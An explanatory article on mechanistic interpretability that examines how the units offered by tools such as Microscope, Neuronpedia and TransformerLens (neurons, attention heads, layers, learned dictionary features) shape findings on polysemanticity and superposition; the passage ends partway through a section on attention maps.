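# How the unit of analysis built into interpretability tools shapes what researchers conclude

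## What is a unit of analysis, and which units do interpretability tools offer?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose numbers come from training on data, so no engineer decides what any given part is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by studying the inside of the network. They look for parts, or patterns of activity, that match something a person can name, and then test whether these cause the behaviour in question.

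The unit of analysis is the part of a network that a study describes, measures or intervenes on. It may be a single neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, a direction in the space of the network's internal vectors, or an entry in a dictionary that a second network has learned. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on language models, argues that the type of unit largely determines which concepts a study can find and which methods can find them. It adds that many methods are built around a unit without any discussion of that choice, and so have the unit's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

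David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, in 1986. Their networks were small enough that they could inspect every activation and weight by hand. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. Researchers therefore inspect modern networks through software, and whoever writes the software decides which units it shows.

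For several years, much of the field held that single neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be worth interpreting, and used learned dictionaries instead. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a November study from the interpretability company Goodfire, that neurons are easier to interpret than the field had assumed. The properties of the networks may have justified the move away from neurons, weak tools may have misled researchers, or both may be partly true.

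### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, each vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers. The model then converts the result into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens that could come next.

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the stream to a shared memory in which different components store and retrieve information. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of separate components.

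The attention block, one of two blocks in a layer, moves information between token positions and consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head compares the current token with earlier ones, assigns each earlier position a weight, and copies information from the heavily weighted positions to the current one. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, a head can match the repeated word to its earlier occurrence and fetch "Sally". Heads are few enough to go through one by one. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) counts 192 in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model.

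The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each token position separately. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give its standard form, which in lighter notation is

h = act(u W₁) W₂

Here u is the vector of d numbers that enters the block, h is the vector that the block adds to the residual stream, and W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights. The product u W₁ has more entries than u, typically 4d, and the function "act" works on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one of the entries in this wider middle stage, and its activation is the number that comes out of "act". One column of W₁ determines what the neuron responds to, and one row of W₂ determines what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone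 and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream.

Many recent models use a gated variant, in which the activation is the product of two numbers computed from the same input. Either number can be positive or negative, so every neuron has four sign combinations, which Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out sometimes have quite different functions. In image networks, where much of the early work took place, "neuron" usually means a channel, which is one detector that the network applies at every position in the picture.

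When researchers take a layer as their unit, they mean the whole vector of activations at that stage. They use "neuron" less consistently. Mueller and colleagues apply the word to any single entry of any activation vector, including the residual stream, while Tigges and colleagues reserve it for the hidden units of the MLP block. The narrower usage has a mathematical reason, which concerns the axes used to write down a vector.

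### Directions, bases and superposition

Suppose a network has two neurons. A picture of a cat produces the activations (1, 0), a dog (0, 1) and a car (0.6, 0.8). Each pair is a point on a plane with one axis for each neuron. A direction is a line through the origin of that plane, or of the much larger space in a real model. The cat direction runs along the axis of neuron 1, while the car direction lies between the two axes and combines both neurons.

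The set of axes is called the basis. Describing the same three points with different axes, such as a pair turned by 45 degrees, changes the coordinates but not the points. For some vectors the choice of axes is a matter of convenience, but for others the architecture singles out one set, called a privileged basis.

MLP layers have a privileged basis, the individual neurons, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. For example, a ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). In axes rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, the same vector has the coordinates (1.41, 0), and a ReLU acting along those axes would leave it unchanged. The network would then compute something else, so the neuron axes are part of what it does. The residual stream has no privileged basis. Components read from it and write to it through matrices, so in principle one could rotate the whole stream, adjust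 every matrix to compensate, and get the same model back, apart from some complications in the normalisation steps. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream to have a meaning of its own, and researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

Even in a privileged basis, an axis may carry more than one concept. In the example, neuron 1 has an activation of 1 for cats and 0.6 for cars, so a single-neuron viewer will show it firing for both. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the best-known real case of a polysemantic neuron, which responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars in an image model.

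One hypothesis about why this happens is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, as with the three concepts in two dimensions here. This works as long as few concepts are active at once. If a picture contains both a cat and a dog, and their activations add, the result is (1, 1). Measured along the car direction, that gives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, a stronger reading than a real car produces. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, but superposition is only one candidate explanation for it. Cammarata instead attributes it to the architecture of the early image models and to weak interpretability tools.

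### Units native to the model and units learned on top of it

Neurons, heads and layers are native units: they exist in the model before anybody studies it, and a program can list them all. Two neurons form three possible groups (each alone, and both together) but infinitely many directions. Even the groups are too many to search in a real model, because n neurons form 2ⁿ − 1 of them. To find a meaningful direction, researchers need a further procedure with its own parameters, and the result is a unit learned on top of the model.

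Feldhus and Kopf make the same distinction, between model components and model abstractions. Mueller and colleagues note that native units are faithful to the model's computation by definition, but people often cannot interpret them. Learned units, they add, are usually easier to interpret, but the procedure that finds them can pick up concepts the model does not contain, and its results vary with the training setup and with chance.

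One such procedure is the probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations with known labels. A probe for cars in the two-neuron example could multiply each activation vector, entry by entry, with the car direction (0.6, 0.8) and add the products. A car scores 1, a cat 0.6 and a dog 0.8. With a cut-off at 0.9, the probe detects every car, but it also flags pictures that contain both a cat and a dog. The researcher finds a car direction but learns nothing about how the network represents cats, because the labels only covered cars.

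A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. In its basic form three equations describe it:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The vector x holds activations from the model under study, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The dictionary has m entries, usually many more than x has dimensions. Entry i has a direction dᵢ of length one, and fᵢ, which is never negative, measures how active that entry is on the given input. The learned vector eᵢ and the learned number cᵢ determine when the entry switches on; the dot between eᵢ and x means multiplying their matching components and adding the results. The vector b is a constant offset. L is the loss, which training minimizes on average over many activation vectors.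 Its first term is the squared distance between x and x̂. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the activations fᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero; the researcher sets its weight λ. Fixing the length of dᵢ prevents training from reducing the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long directions. Each entry of the finished dictionary is called a dictionary feature. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few activations.

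If the two-neuron network has a dictionary with three entries, for cat, dog and car, and b is zero, the car vector (0.6, 0.8) has two exact reconstructions. One uses the car entry at strength 1, with a penalty of 1.0λ. The other uses cat at 0.6 and dog at 0.8, with a penalty of 1.4λ. Both have zero reconstruction error, so the SAE uses the car entry because its penalty is lower. With only cat and dog in the dictionary, every car is described as a mixture of a faint cat and a somewhat stronger dog. But the larger dictionary misdescribes the picture with both animals, (1, 1). Reconstructing it from cat and dog incurs a penalty of 2.0λ, while car at 1.25 plus cat at 0.25 gives the same vector with a penalty of 1.5λ, so the description omits the dog.

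The network's activations for a given picture are the same in all these cases, but the answer to whether the network has a unit for cars changes with the tool. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an SAE as a learned change of basis, which training pushes towards sparsity in the hope that sparse coordinates will be interpretable. They warn that even interpretable coordinates are not necessarily the only possible set.

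Researchers also train transcoders, which have the same kind of sparse dictionary but are trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. Transcoder features can then replace the neurons when researchers trace a computation from layer to layer. This tracing produces a circuit, a small set of connected units that together carry out a behaviour. A circuit can consist of any of the units above, so what it shows depends on which unit the researchers chose.

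### What the builder of a tool decides

Joshi and colleagues borrow an idea from the psychology of perception, that what an observer can discover depends on the interactions available. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. The builder of an interpretability tool determines which interactions its users have by choosing which units the tool displays, which ones users can change, and how the tool condenses each unit into something a person can understand.

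Microscope is a clear example of a display choice. OpenAI built it around the neurons of eight vision models and gave each neuron its own web link, so that anyone who read a claim about a "car detector" could immediately look at that neuron. Its makers say that browsing neurons in seconds instead of minutes led to unexpected finds, such as neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture.

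A Neuronpedia page for a current language model opens with a box for jumping to an SAE and another for jumping to one of its features. Further down is a viewer for attention heads, which Lin and Chanin added in June 2026 with more than 36,000 heads from 37 models. Anthropic's researchers, who built the underlying viewer, explain on the Transformer Circuits Thread that heads are harder to display than neurons because a head's output has many dimensions, its behaviour combines two separate circuits, and it acts across the whole text at once.

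The table below lists widely used tools and two neuron viewers from 2026, in order of release. InfoQ (2020) reported the release of Microscope. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) gives the makers and years of the logit lens, TransformerLens and NNsight. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Neuronpedia's code repository to June 2023.

| Tool | Date | Maker | Default unit | What it opens on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
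| BertViz | 2019 | Jesse Vig | Attention head | Lines from each token to the tokens it attends to, with a colour for each head |
| OpenAI Microscope | April 2020 | OpenAI | Neuron (channel of a vision model) | A model's layers, each with pictures for hundreds of units |
| Logit lens | August 2020 | nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger | Layer | A grid of next-token guesses, by layer and token position |
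| TransformerLens | 2022 | Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom | Neuron, head or layer | A loaded model with a named store of its activations |
| Neuronpedia | June 2023 | Johnny Lin | Dictionary feature | Boxes for jumping to an SAE or a feature |
| NNsight | 2024 | Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues | Any module, such as a layer or block | The model's original code, under its developers' names |
| circuit-tracer | 2025 | Anthropic fellows with Decode Research | Transcoder feature | A graph of the features behind one predicted token |
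| GLUScope | February 2026 | Gerstner and Schütze | Neuron | Text examples for each of the four sign combinations |
| Neuron atlas | November 2026 | Goodfire | Neuron | Single MLP neurons |

Few recent tools start from neurons. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), most now use learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in ordinary language. Neuronpedia is still named after neurons, but the first tools on its 2026 home page are a lens that lists words it finds in the activations, a model that translates activations into text, an axis for an assistant's character, and circuit-tracer.

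Some tools in the table are programming libraries with little or no display, so their builders influence users through what the library makes easy to change. Standard changes include ablation, which removes a unit's contribution; activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation with its value from another input; and steering, which adds a vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. TransformerLens lets users store any internal activation and edit, remove or replace it while the model runs. Versions 1 and 2 fitted every supported model into one common implementation, so code for one model's heads also ran on another's. Mueller and colleagues judge that this design tends to encourage work on neurons, heads and layers, which the library supports directly. They say the same of NeuroX for neurons, while pyvene suits researchers looking for subspaces (several directions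 taken together) that don't line up with any neuron. NNsight leaves the model's code unchanged and favours no unit as strongly, but its users have to work with different component names in each model family.

Dumas wrote nnterp to fix the naming problem by giving every supported model the same labels for the inputs and outputs of layers, attention blocks and MLP blocks. Support for neurons, the activations inside the MLP block, was still listed as future work. Users can reach neurons by using NNsight directly, but layers and blocks are easier to access.

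The result of an intervention depends on the unit it changes. Setting neuron 1 to zero in the two-neuron network removes the cat and changes the car to (0, 0.8), which looks like a weak dog. Removing the car direction instead eliminates the car but also changes the cat to (0.64, −0.48). Mueller and colleagues note that replacing a whole layer's activations with those from another input just gives the output for that other input, because everything downstream passes through the layer. This test would succeed at any layer, so on its own it can't show where in the network a particular computation happens.

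Tools also summarise a unit's activations, because a neuron's activations on a large body of text run to millions of numbers, too many for anyone to read. Many viewers show the top-activating examples, the inputs on which the unit responds most strongly. In the two-neuron network, every cat activates neuron 1 more strongly than any car does, so a viewer that shows only the top twenty pictures from a large collection will show twenty cats, and the neuron will look monosemantic. The cars will appear too if the viewer samples the whole range of activations. Heat maps colour each token by the unit's activation or, for an attention head, show which tokens attend to which. They keep more of the context but cover only a few passages at a time.

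A written label is the most compressed description of a unit. In the method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, GPT-4 receives text that strongly activates a neuron and writes a short description. A model then predicts the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of 1. A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple description, that the labelling model wrote a poor description, or that the predicting model used a good one badly.

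Labels for learned features also depend on the labeller. Neuronpedia lists two labels for feature 20262 of a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-27B. The first, generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is "names in categories or lists". The second, generated by o4-mini with a different prompting method, is much narrower. It describes Latin names of species and uses the word "neuron" for the dictionary feature.

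## How did looking at single neurons produce the idea of polysemanticity?

Older computer-vision systems used features that engineers had designed, such as a histogram of the colours in a picture, and anyone could say what each one measured. Researchers carried this habit of interpreting features one at a time over to neural networks, and looked for the meaning of each hidden unit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, pointed out that this approach assumes the neurons form a special set of axes, better suited to carrying meaning than any other. For much of the following decade, image researchers either tested that assumption or relied on it.

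### Two ways to picture what a neuron responds to

To find a neuron's top-activating examples, a researcher runs a large collection of pictures through the network, records the neuron's activation on each, sorts the pictures by that number and looks at the first ten or so. Szegedy and colleagues write the search as

x′ = the picture x in the collection that maximizes φ(x) · eᵢ

Here φ(x) is the vector of a layer's activations, and eᵢ is a vector with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, so φ(x) · eᵢ is the activation of neuron i.

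Feature visualisation creates a picture instead of searching for one. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009 as activation maximisation, which the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) defines as

x* = the picture x that maximizes aᵢ(θ, x)

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and θ stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed. The procedure usually starts from random noise. A program runs the picture through the network, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats this many times. Left alone, it tends to produce patterns that excite the neuron but look like nothing recognisable. Researchers therefore add constraints. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, lists penalties on differences between neighbouring pixels and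 the use of a second network that has learned what natural pictures look like. What the viewer finally sees depends on these constraints as well as on the neuron.

If a photograph of a car on a road activates a neuron, the neuron could be responding to the wheels, the windows or the tarmac. In an optimised picture, every element is there because it raised the activation. But optimisation usually gives a single extreme example. Vogt's seminar slides on the method show a neuron whose optimised picture suggests the top of a dog's head, with curved fur and eyes. When the program has to produce several distinct pictures, they show that plain brown fur is enough to activate the neuron.

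### Are neurons better axes than random directions?

Szegedy and colleagues tested the assumption by replacing eᵢ with a vector of random numbers, so that the search returned the pictures furthest along a random direction. They used AlexNet, which classifies photographs, and a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The top pictures for one MNIST neuron were zeros, fives and sixes with a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction were twos with a loop at the lower left. The researchers judged by eye that the random directions were as meaningful as the neurons, and concluded that the space of activations as a whole holds the meaning, rather than the individual units.

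The comparison had no score and no control rows of randomly chosen pictures. It also covered only the very top of each ranking, where pictures may resemble each other for reasons mostly unrelated to the direction.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a measurement. They assembled a collection of pictures in which people had labelled well over a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron (here a channel of an image network), they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They marked the regions above that level and compared them with the labelled regions for each concept:

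IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

M is the set of pixels where the neuron is highly active, L is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, and IoU ("intersection over union") is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. A neuron counted as a detector if its IoU exceeded 0.04, which is a low bar. If M has 1,000 pixels, L has 1,500 and they share 100, the IoU is 100/2,400, or about 0.042, and the neuron passes. According to the paper, other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked against each other.

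They also asked people to check the labels. For neurons that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because the collection had few words for simple visual patterns.

Bau and colleagues then multiplied each activation vector from the 256 neurons of that last layer by a random rotation matrix Q, which gave 256 new axes, each a mixture of all the neurons. The new axes matched 80% fewer concepts than the old ones. If meaning were spread evenly over all directions, they should have matched about as many. Partial rotations caused smaller losses. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly by multiplying by the transpose of Q, so the rotated network classifies every picture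 just as before. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

This evidence is much stronger than the rows of digits, and it supports the opposite conclusion. However, the two studies tested directions differently, and a random direction can return ten similar pictures without matching any concept on a list. The neuron was a reasonable starting unit for the image networks that Bau and colleagues tested.

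However, their method could not reveal neurons with several meanings, because they kept only the highest-scoring label when a neuron passed the threshold for more than one concept. They would have counted a neuron for cats and cars as either a cat detector or a car detector.

### Does a selective neuron matter to the network?

A neuron can match a concept closely and still have little effect on the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed a measure from neuroscience to test this:

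selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here, μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all other classes. A neuron that is active for only one class scores 1, and a neuron equally active for all classes scores 0. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, neuron 1 has an activation of 1 for cats, 0 for dogs and 0.6 for cars. Its μ_rest is 0.3, so its selectivity is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. A reader can tell from this score that the neuron is not purely a cat detector, but not that it also responds to cars.

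Morcos and colleagues measured each neuron's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the network's error grew. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095 on a scale from −1 to 1. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of that effect came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons, or the pictures that excite them most, might mislead researchers about how networks work.

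The warning is somewhat broader than the data support. A neuron that detects curves helps to recognise many classes, so it has low class selectivity even though its meaning is clear. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as curves. Averaging the damage over all classes can also hide a neuron that is essential to one of them. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes networks that break the recognition of a particular type of scene into visual concepts represented by single units. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite that work as evidence that manipulating interpretable units changes a network's behaviour. In their view, selectivity and causal contribution are different properties, and neither is enough to establish how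 the whole computation is organised.

### Cat faces, car fronts and "Zoom In"

Researchers found neurons that fitted no single description before anyone in the field called them polysemantic. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) introduced a method that makes a separate picture for each kind of input that excites a neuron. It averages small groups of similar images and starts the optimisation from each average. In the fully connected layers near the output of an image classifier, the method often failed to separate the kinds of input. For some neurons, every starting average led to the same hybrid, such as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub. The authors took this as a sign of how little anyone knew about what these neurons did.

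A year later, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization*, which made diversity a standard part of the method. One of their examples was neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, a Google image classifier. The neuron's pictures showed cats, foxes and cars.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made the same neuron famous. The essay aimed to reverse-engineer InceptionV1, with the neuron as the starting point. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), a set of slides, gives the plan in two steps: understand all the neurons correctly, then understand the weights that connect them.

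*Zoom In* was mostly optimistic about understanding neurons. After thousands of hours studying them, the researchers believed that a typical neuron, or in some cases another direction in activation space, was understandable. Their best case was a family of curve detectors, which they supported with seven kinds of evidence. Images optimised to activate the neurons contained curves, and so did the photographs that activated them most. The neurons also responded as expected to artificial curves. When the researchers rotated a curve, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation took over. The incoming weights could be read as a procedure for finding curves, and later neurons used the detectors' output to build circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set weights by hand according to their explanation and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

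Neuron 55 was an exception. It responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers considered whether it was detecting something that cats and cars have in common, but rejected this because the pictures optimised to activate it showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. They called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle to tracing circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between meanings, which can't be examined individually.

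The essay based its explanation of polysemantic neurons on one circuit. Layer mixed4c contains a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The authors expected a better car detector in the next layer, but the car neuron's output went to a number of neurons that mainly seemed to detect dogs. Since the network had a clean car neuron and then mixed its signal with others, they inferred that the mixing was in some sense deliberate, and they called it superposition. It would save neurons for more important tasks, and a later layer could still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

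The weights into the dog neurons are direct evidence that the car signal spreads to them. The essay did not demonstrate that any later neuron recovers the car signal from their combined activity, which would be needed to show that the network stores it there for later use. The essay presented its claims as speculative, and Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, has since rejected the superposition interpretation.

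### What the word "polysemantic" takes for granted

When researchers call a neuron polysemantic, they have observed that it activates strongly on both cat faces and car fronts, for example. They have also chosen to treat the neuron as the thing that ought to have a meaning, and judged that cats and cars are unrelated.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the concepts a person brings to the pictures, and sometimes on how hard that person looks for a connection between them. *Zoom In* also describes a neuron that responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. Its glossary calls this neuron multifaceted, not polysemantic, because both cases belong to one concept.

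Whether something is polysemantic depends on the unit being examined, even if everyone agrees about the concepts. In the two-neuron network, neuron 1 is polysemantic, but the SAE dictionary entries for cat, dog and car are not. The question makes little sense for a whole layer, since a layer is active on every input. So a researcher has to pick the neuron as the unit before the word can apply, and polysemanticity counts as a problem only for someone who expected each neuron to have one meaning.

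The polysemanticity seen in InceptionV1 is real, since a ReLU acts on each neuron separately and the same neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts. This observation shows how two human concepts line up with the network's axes, but not why they do, or whether the network groups inputs by some other logic. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test, because researchers tend to assume that a network is organised at whatever level their method gave good results.

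### Neurons in language models

The question of axes became more confusing when researchers moved to text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model from Google. For each sentence, they took BERT's final-layer vector for a special marker at the beginning and called each of its 768 entries a neuron, although these are not neurons in the narrower sense used here.

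They first looked at entry 221 with 164,246 sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora. The sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the entry seemed to stand for song titles. With passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. With sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have reached a clear but wrong interpretation.

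To find out how common this was, the researchers used four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern.

| What the ten sentences had in common | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of one entry ("neuron") | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Nothing (chosen at random) | 29 | 14% |

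Single entries averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions looked just as meaningful as single entries, as they had to Szegedy and colleagues eight years earlier. Unlike the earlier work, this study had a control, which showed that the annotators' imagination accounted for some of the patterns but not all of them. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

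Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to how the sentences are arranged in the vector space. A simple classifier could use the vectors to tell which of the four collections a sentence came from, so each collection largely occupies its own region. Within a region, sentences on similar topics lie close together. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore tend to be neighbours and to share a topic, whether or not the direction represents anything. The same mechanism might explain the neat rows of digits in 2013, though nobody showed this for those networks.

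The study also found signs of directions with a stable meaning. For 1.9% of the entry-word pairs it examined, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the entry's activation increased, in all four collections. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show such a trend in one collection, and far fewer would in all four. These trends appear across the whole range of activations, so a list of the ten top sentences would usually miss them.

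The vector that the researchers studied has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its entries to be special. The result therefore doesn't show that neurons in general are no better than random directions. But the weakness of the display applies to other units too. A unit can look monosemantic in a short list from one source of text and polysemantic when lists from several sources are combined.

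Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did study the hidden units of MLP blocks. For the labelling method described in the previous section, they ran about 60,000 short text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the five that activated each neuron most. Only about 0.3% of the neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata said that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

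Several other results from the project suggest that these figures partly measure the labeller as well as the neurons. OpenAI reported that scores for the same neurons rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and again when GPT-4 thought up counterexamples and revised its first attempt. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. But scores also rose when the researchers kept the labeller the same and trained models with different activation functions, so some of the difficulty lay in GPT-2 itself.

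OpenAI suggested that low scores might be due to polysemanticity, or to a neuron representing a single concept for which people have no word. The method also described only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on later computation. A neuron that fires on full stops would get the same description whether it helps the model produce a capital letter or count sentences.

Descriptions with high scores were also unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron was active on all and only the text its description covered, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect the descriptions implied. The paper ends by questioning whether ordinary language is a good medium for explanations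 and whether the neuron is the best level of analysis, and its results could reflect a problem with either.

### From an observation to a hypothesis

By the time of the GPT-2 study, many researchers already had an explanation for unreadable neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) asked why neurons in large language models seemed to correspond so rarely to clean features. They built networks small enough to understand completely and trained them on artificial data, so they knew in advance which concepts the data contained.

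Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each concept. A concept is absent, with the value 0, with probability S, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a vector h with only m entries, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

W is a matrix of learned weights, Wᵀ is its transpose, and b is a vector of learned offsets. The loss L is the sum of the squared errors over all concepts and inputs, with each squared error multiplied by the concept's importance Iᵢ.

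The smallest case has two concepts and one dimension. Suppose W is (1, −1) and b is zero. If only the first concept is present, with strength 0.8, then h = 0.8. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives (0.8, −0.8), and the ReLU turns the negative number into zero, so the network recovers (0.8, 0). If only the second concept is present, with strength 0.5, then h = −0.5 and the network recovers (0, 0.5). The single number h can therefore store two concepts, but the scheme fails when both are present. The input (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and a reconstruction of (0.3, 0), which gets both strengths wrong.

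Whether sharing a dimension is worthwhile depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, exactly one is present in 9.5% of inputs and both in 0.25%, so the network gains far more from storing the extra concept than it loses when both are present. If both are nearly always present, the network does better to store one and ignore the other. Without the ReLU, the unwanted −0.8 would remain in the output, and sharing a dimension would never be worthwhile.

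Larger versions behaved the same way. With 20 concepts and five dimensions, a network without the ReLU always kept the five most important concepts and dropped the rest. A network with the ReLU did the same when concepts were always present, but stored more of them as they became rarer. Given two dimensions and five equally important concepts, each present in 5% of inputs, the network arranged the concepts as a regular pentagon. As the researchers varied rarity and importance, a concept switched abruptly between being ignored, sharing a dimension and having its own. They also trained small networks that could compute the absolute values of concepts stored this way, which showed that networks can compute in superposition as well as store concepts in it.

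These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and they explain when it is useful. Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration in any neural network. But they set up the conditions that make superposition likely. They gave the network more concepts than dimensions, made most concepts rare, and used a loss that rewarded the network for recovering every one. Nobody knows the corresponding list of concepts for a real model. The researchers say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and they suspect that the neat geometry is partly an artifact of the toy model.

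"Toy Models of Superposition" argues that real networks resemble its toy ones mainly because the toy results agree with what researchers had seen of polysemantic neurons. This support is weaker than it may appear, since polysemantic neurons had suggested the hypothesis in the first place and any other cause of polysemanticity would fit them too. The paper also kept the neuron as the standard of comparison. Of several possible definitions of a feature, it was written with one in mind that refers to the neurons of sufficiently large models. On this view, a real network imitates a larger one in which each feature has its own neuron.

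If the hypothesis is right and a network stores concepts in overlapping directions, a complete list of its neurons is not a list of its concepts. Elhage and colleagues proposed three remedies: training models without superposition, finding the overlapping directions after training with a learned dictionary, or combining the two. They could remove superposition from the toy networks by penalising activity in h, but this raised the loss, and they expected the increase to be large in serious models. Learning a dictionary after training did not affect the model's performance, and Anthropic took that approach in *Towards Monosemanticity* the following year.

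Other researchers soon treated the observation as settled. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) names polysemanticity as one of the main reasons to prefer directions over neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) calls it "well known" that individual neurons are often polysemantic, even though it studies neurons that recur across separately trained models.

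## What do displays of attention heads lead researchers to conclude?

Single neurons proved hard to interpret in language models, but attention heads are easy to display. An attention map shows how much weight a head gives each position in the text. In a viewer such as BertViz, a thick line from a pronoun to a name looks like an explanation of how the model determined whom the pronoun refers to.

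### What an attention map shows and omits

For every token, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query q, a key k and a value v. It combines them in two steps:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The first step takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at every position j and converts these products into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. (Transformers usually divide the products by a constant before converting them.) The second step multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. A further matrix converts the sum, oᵢ, into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

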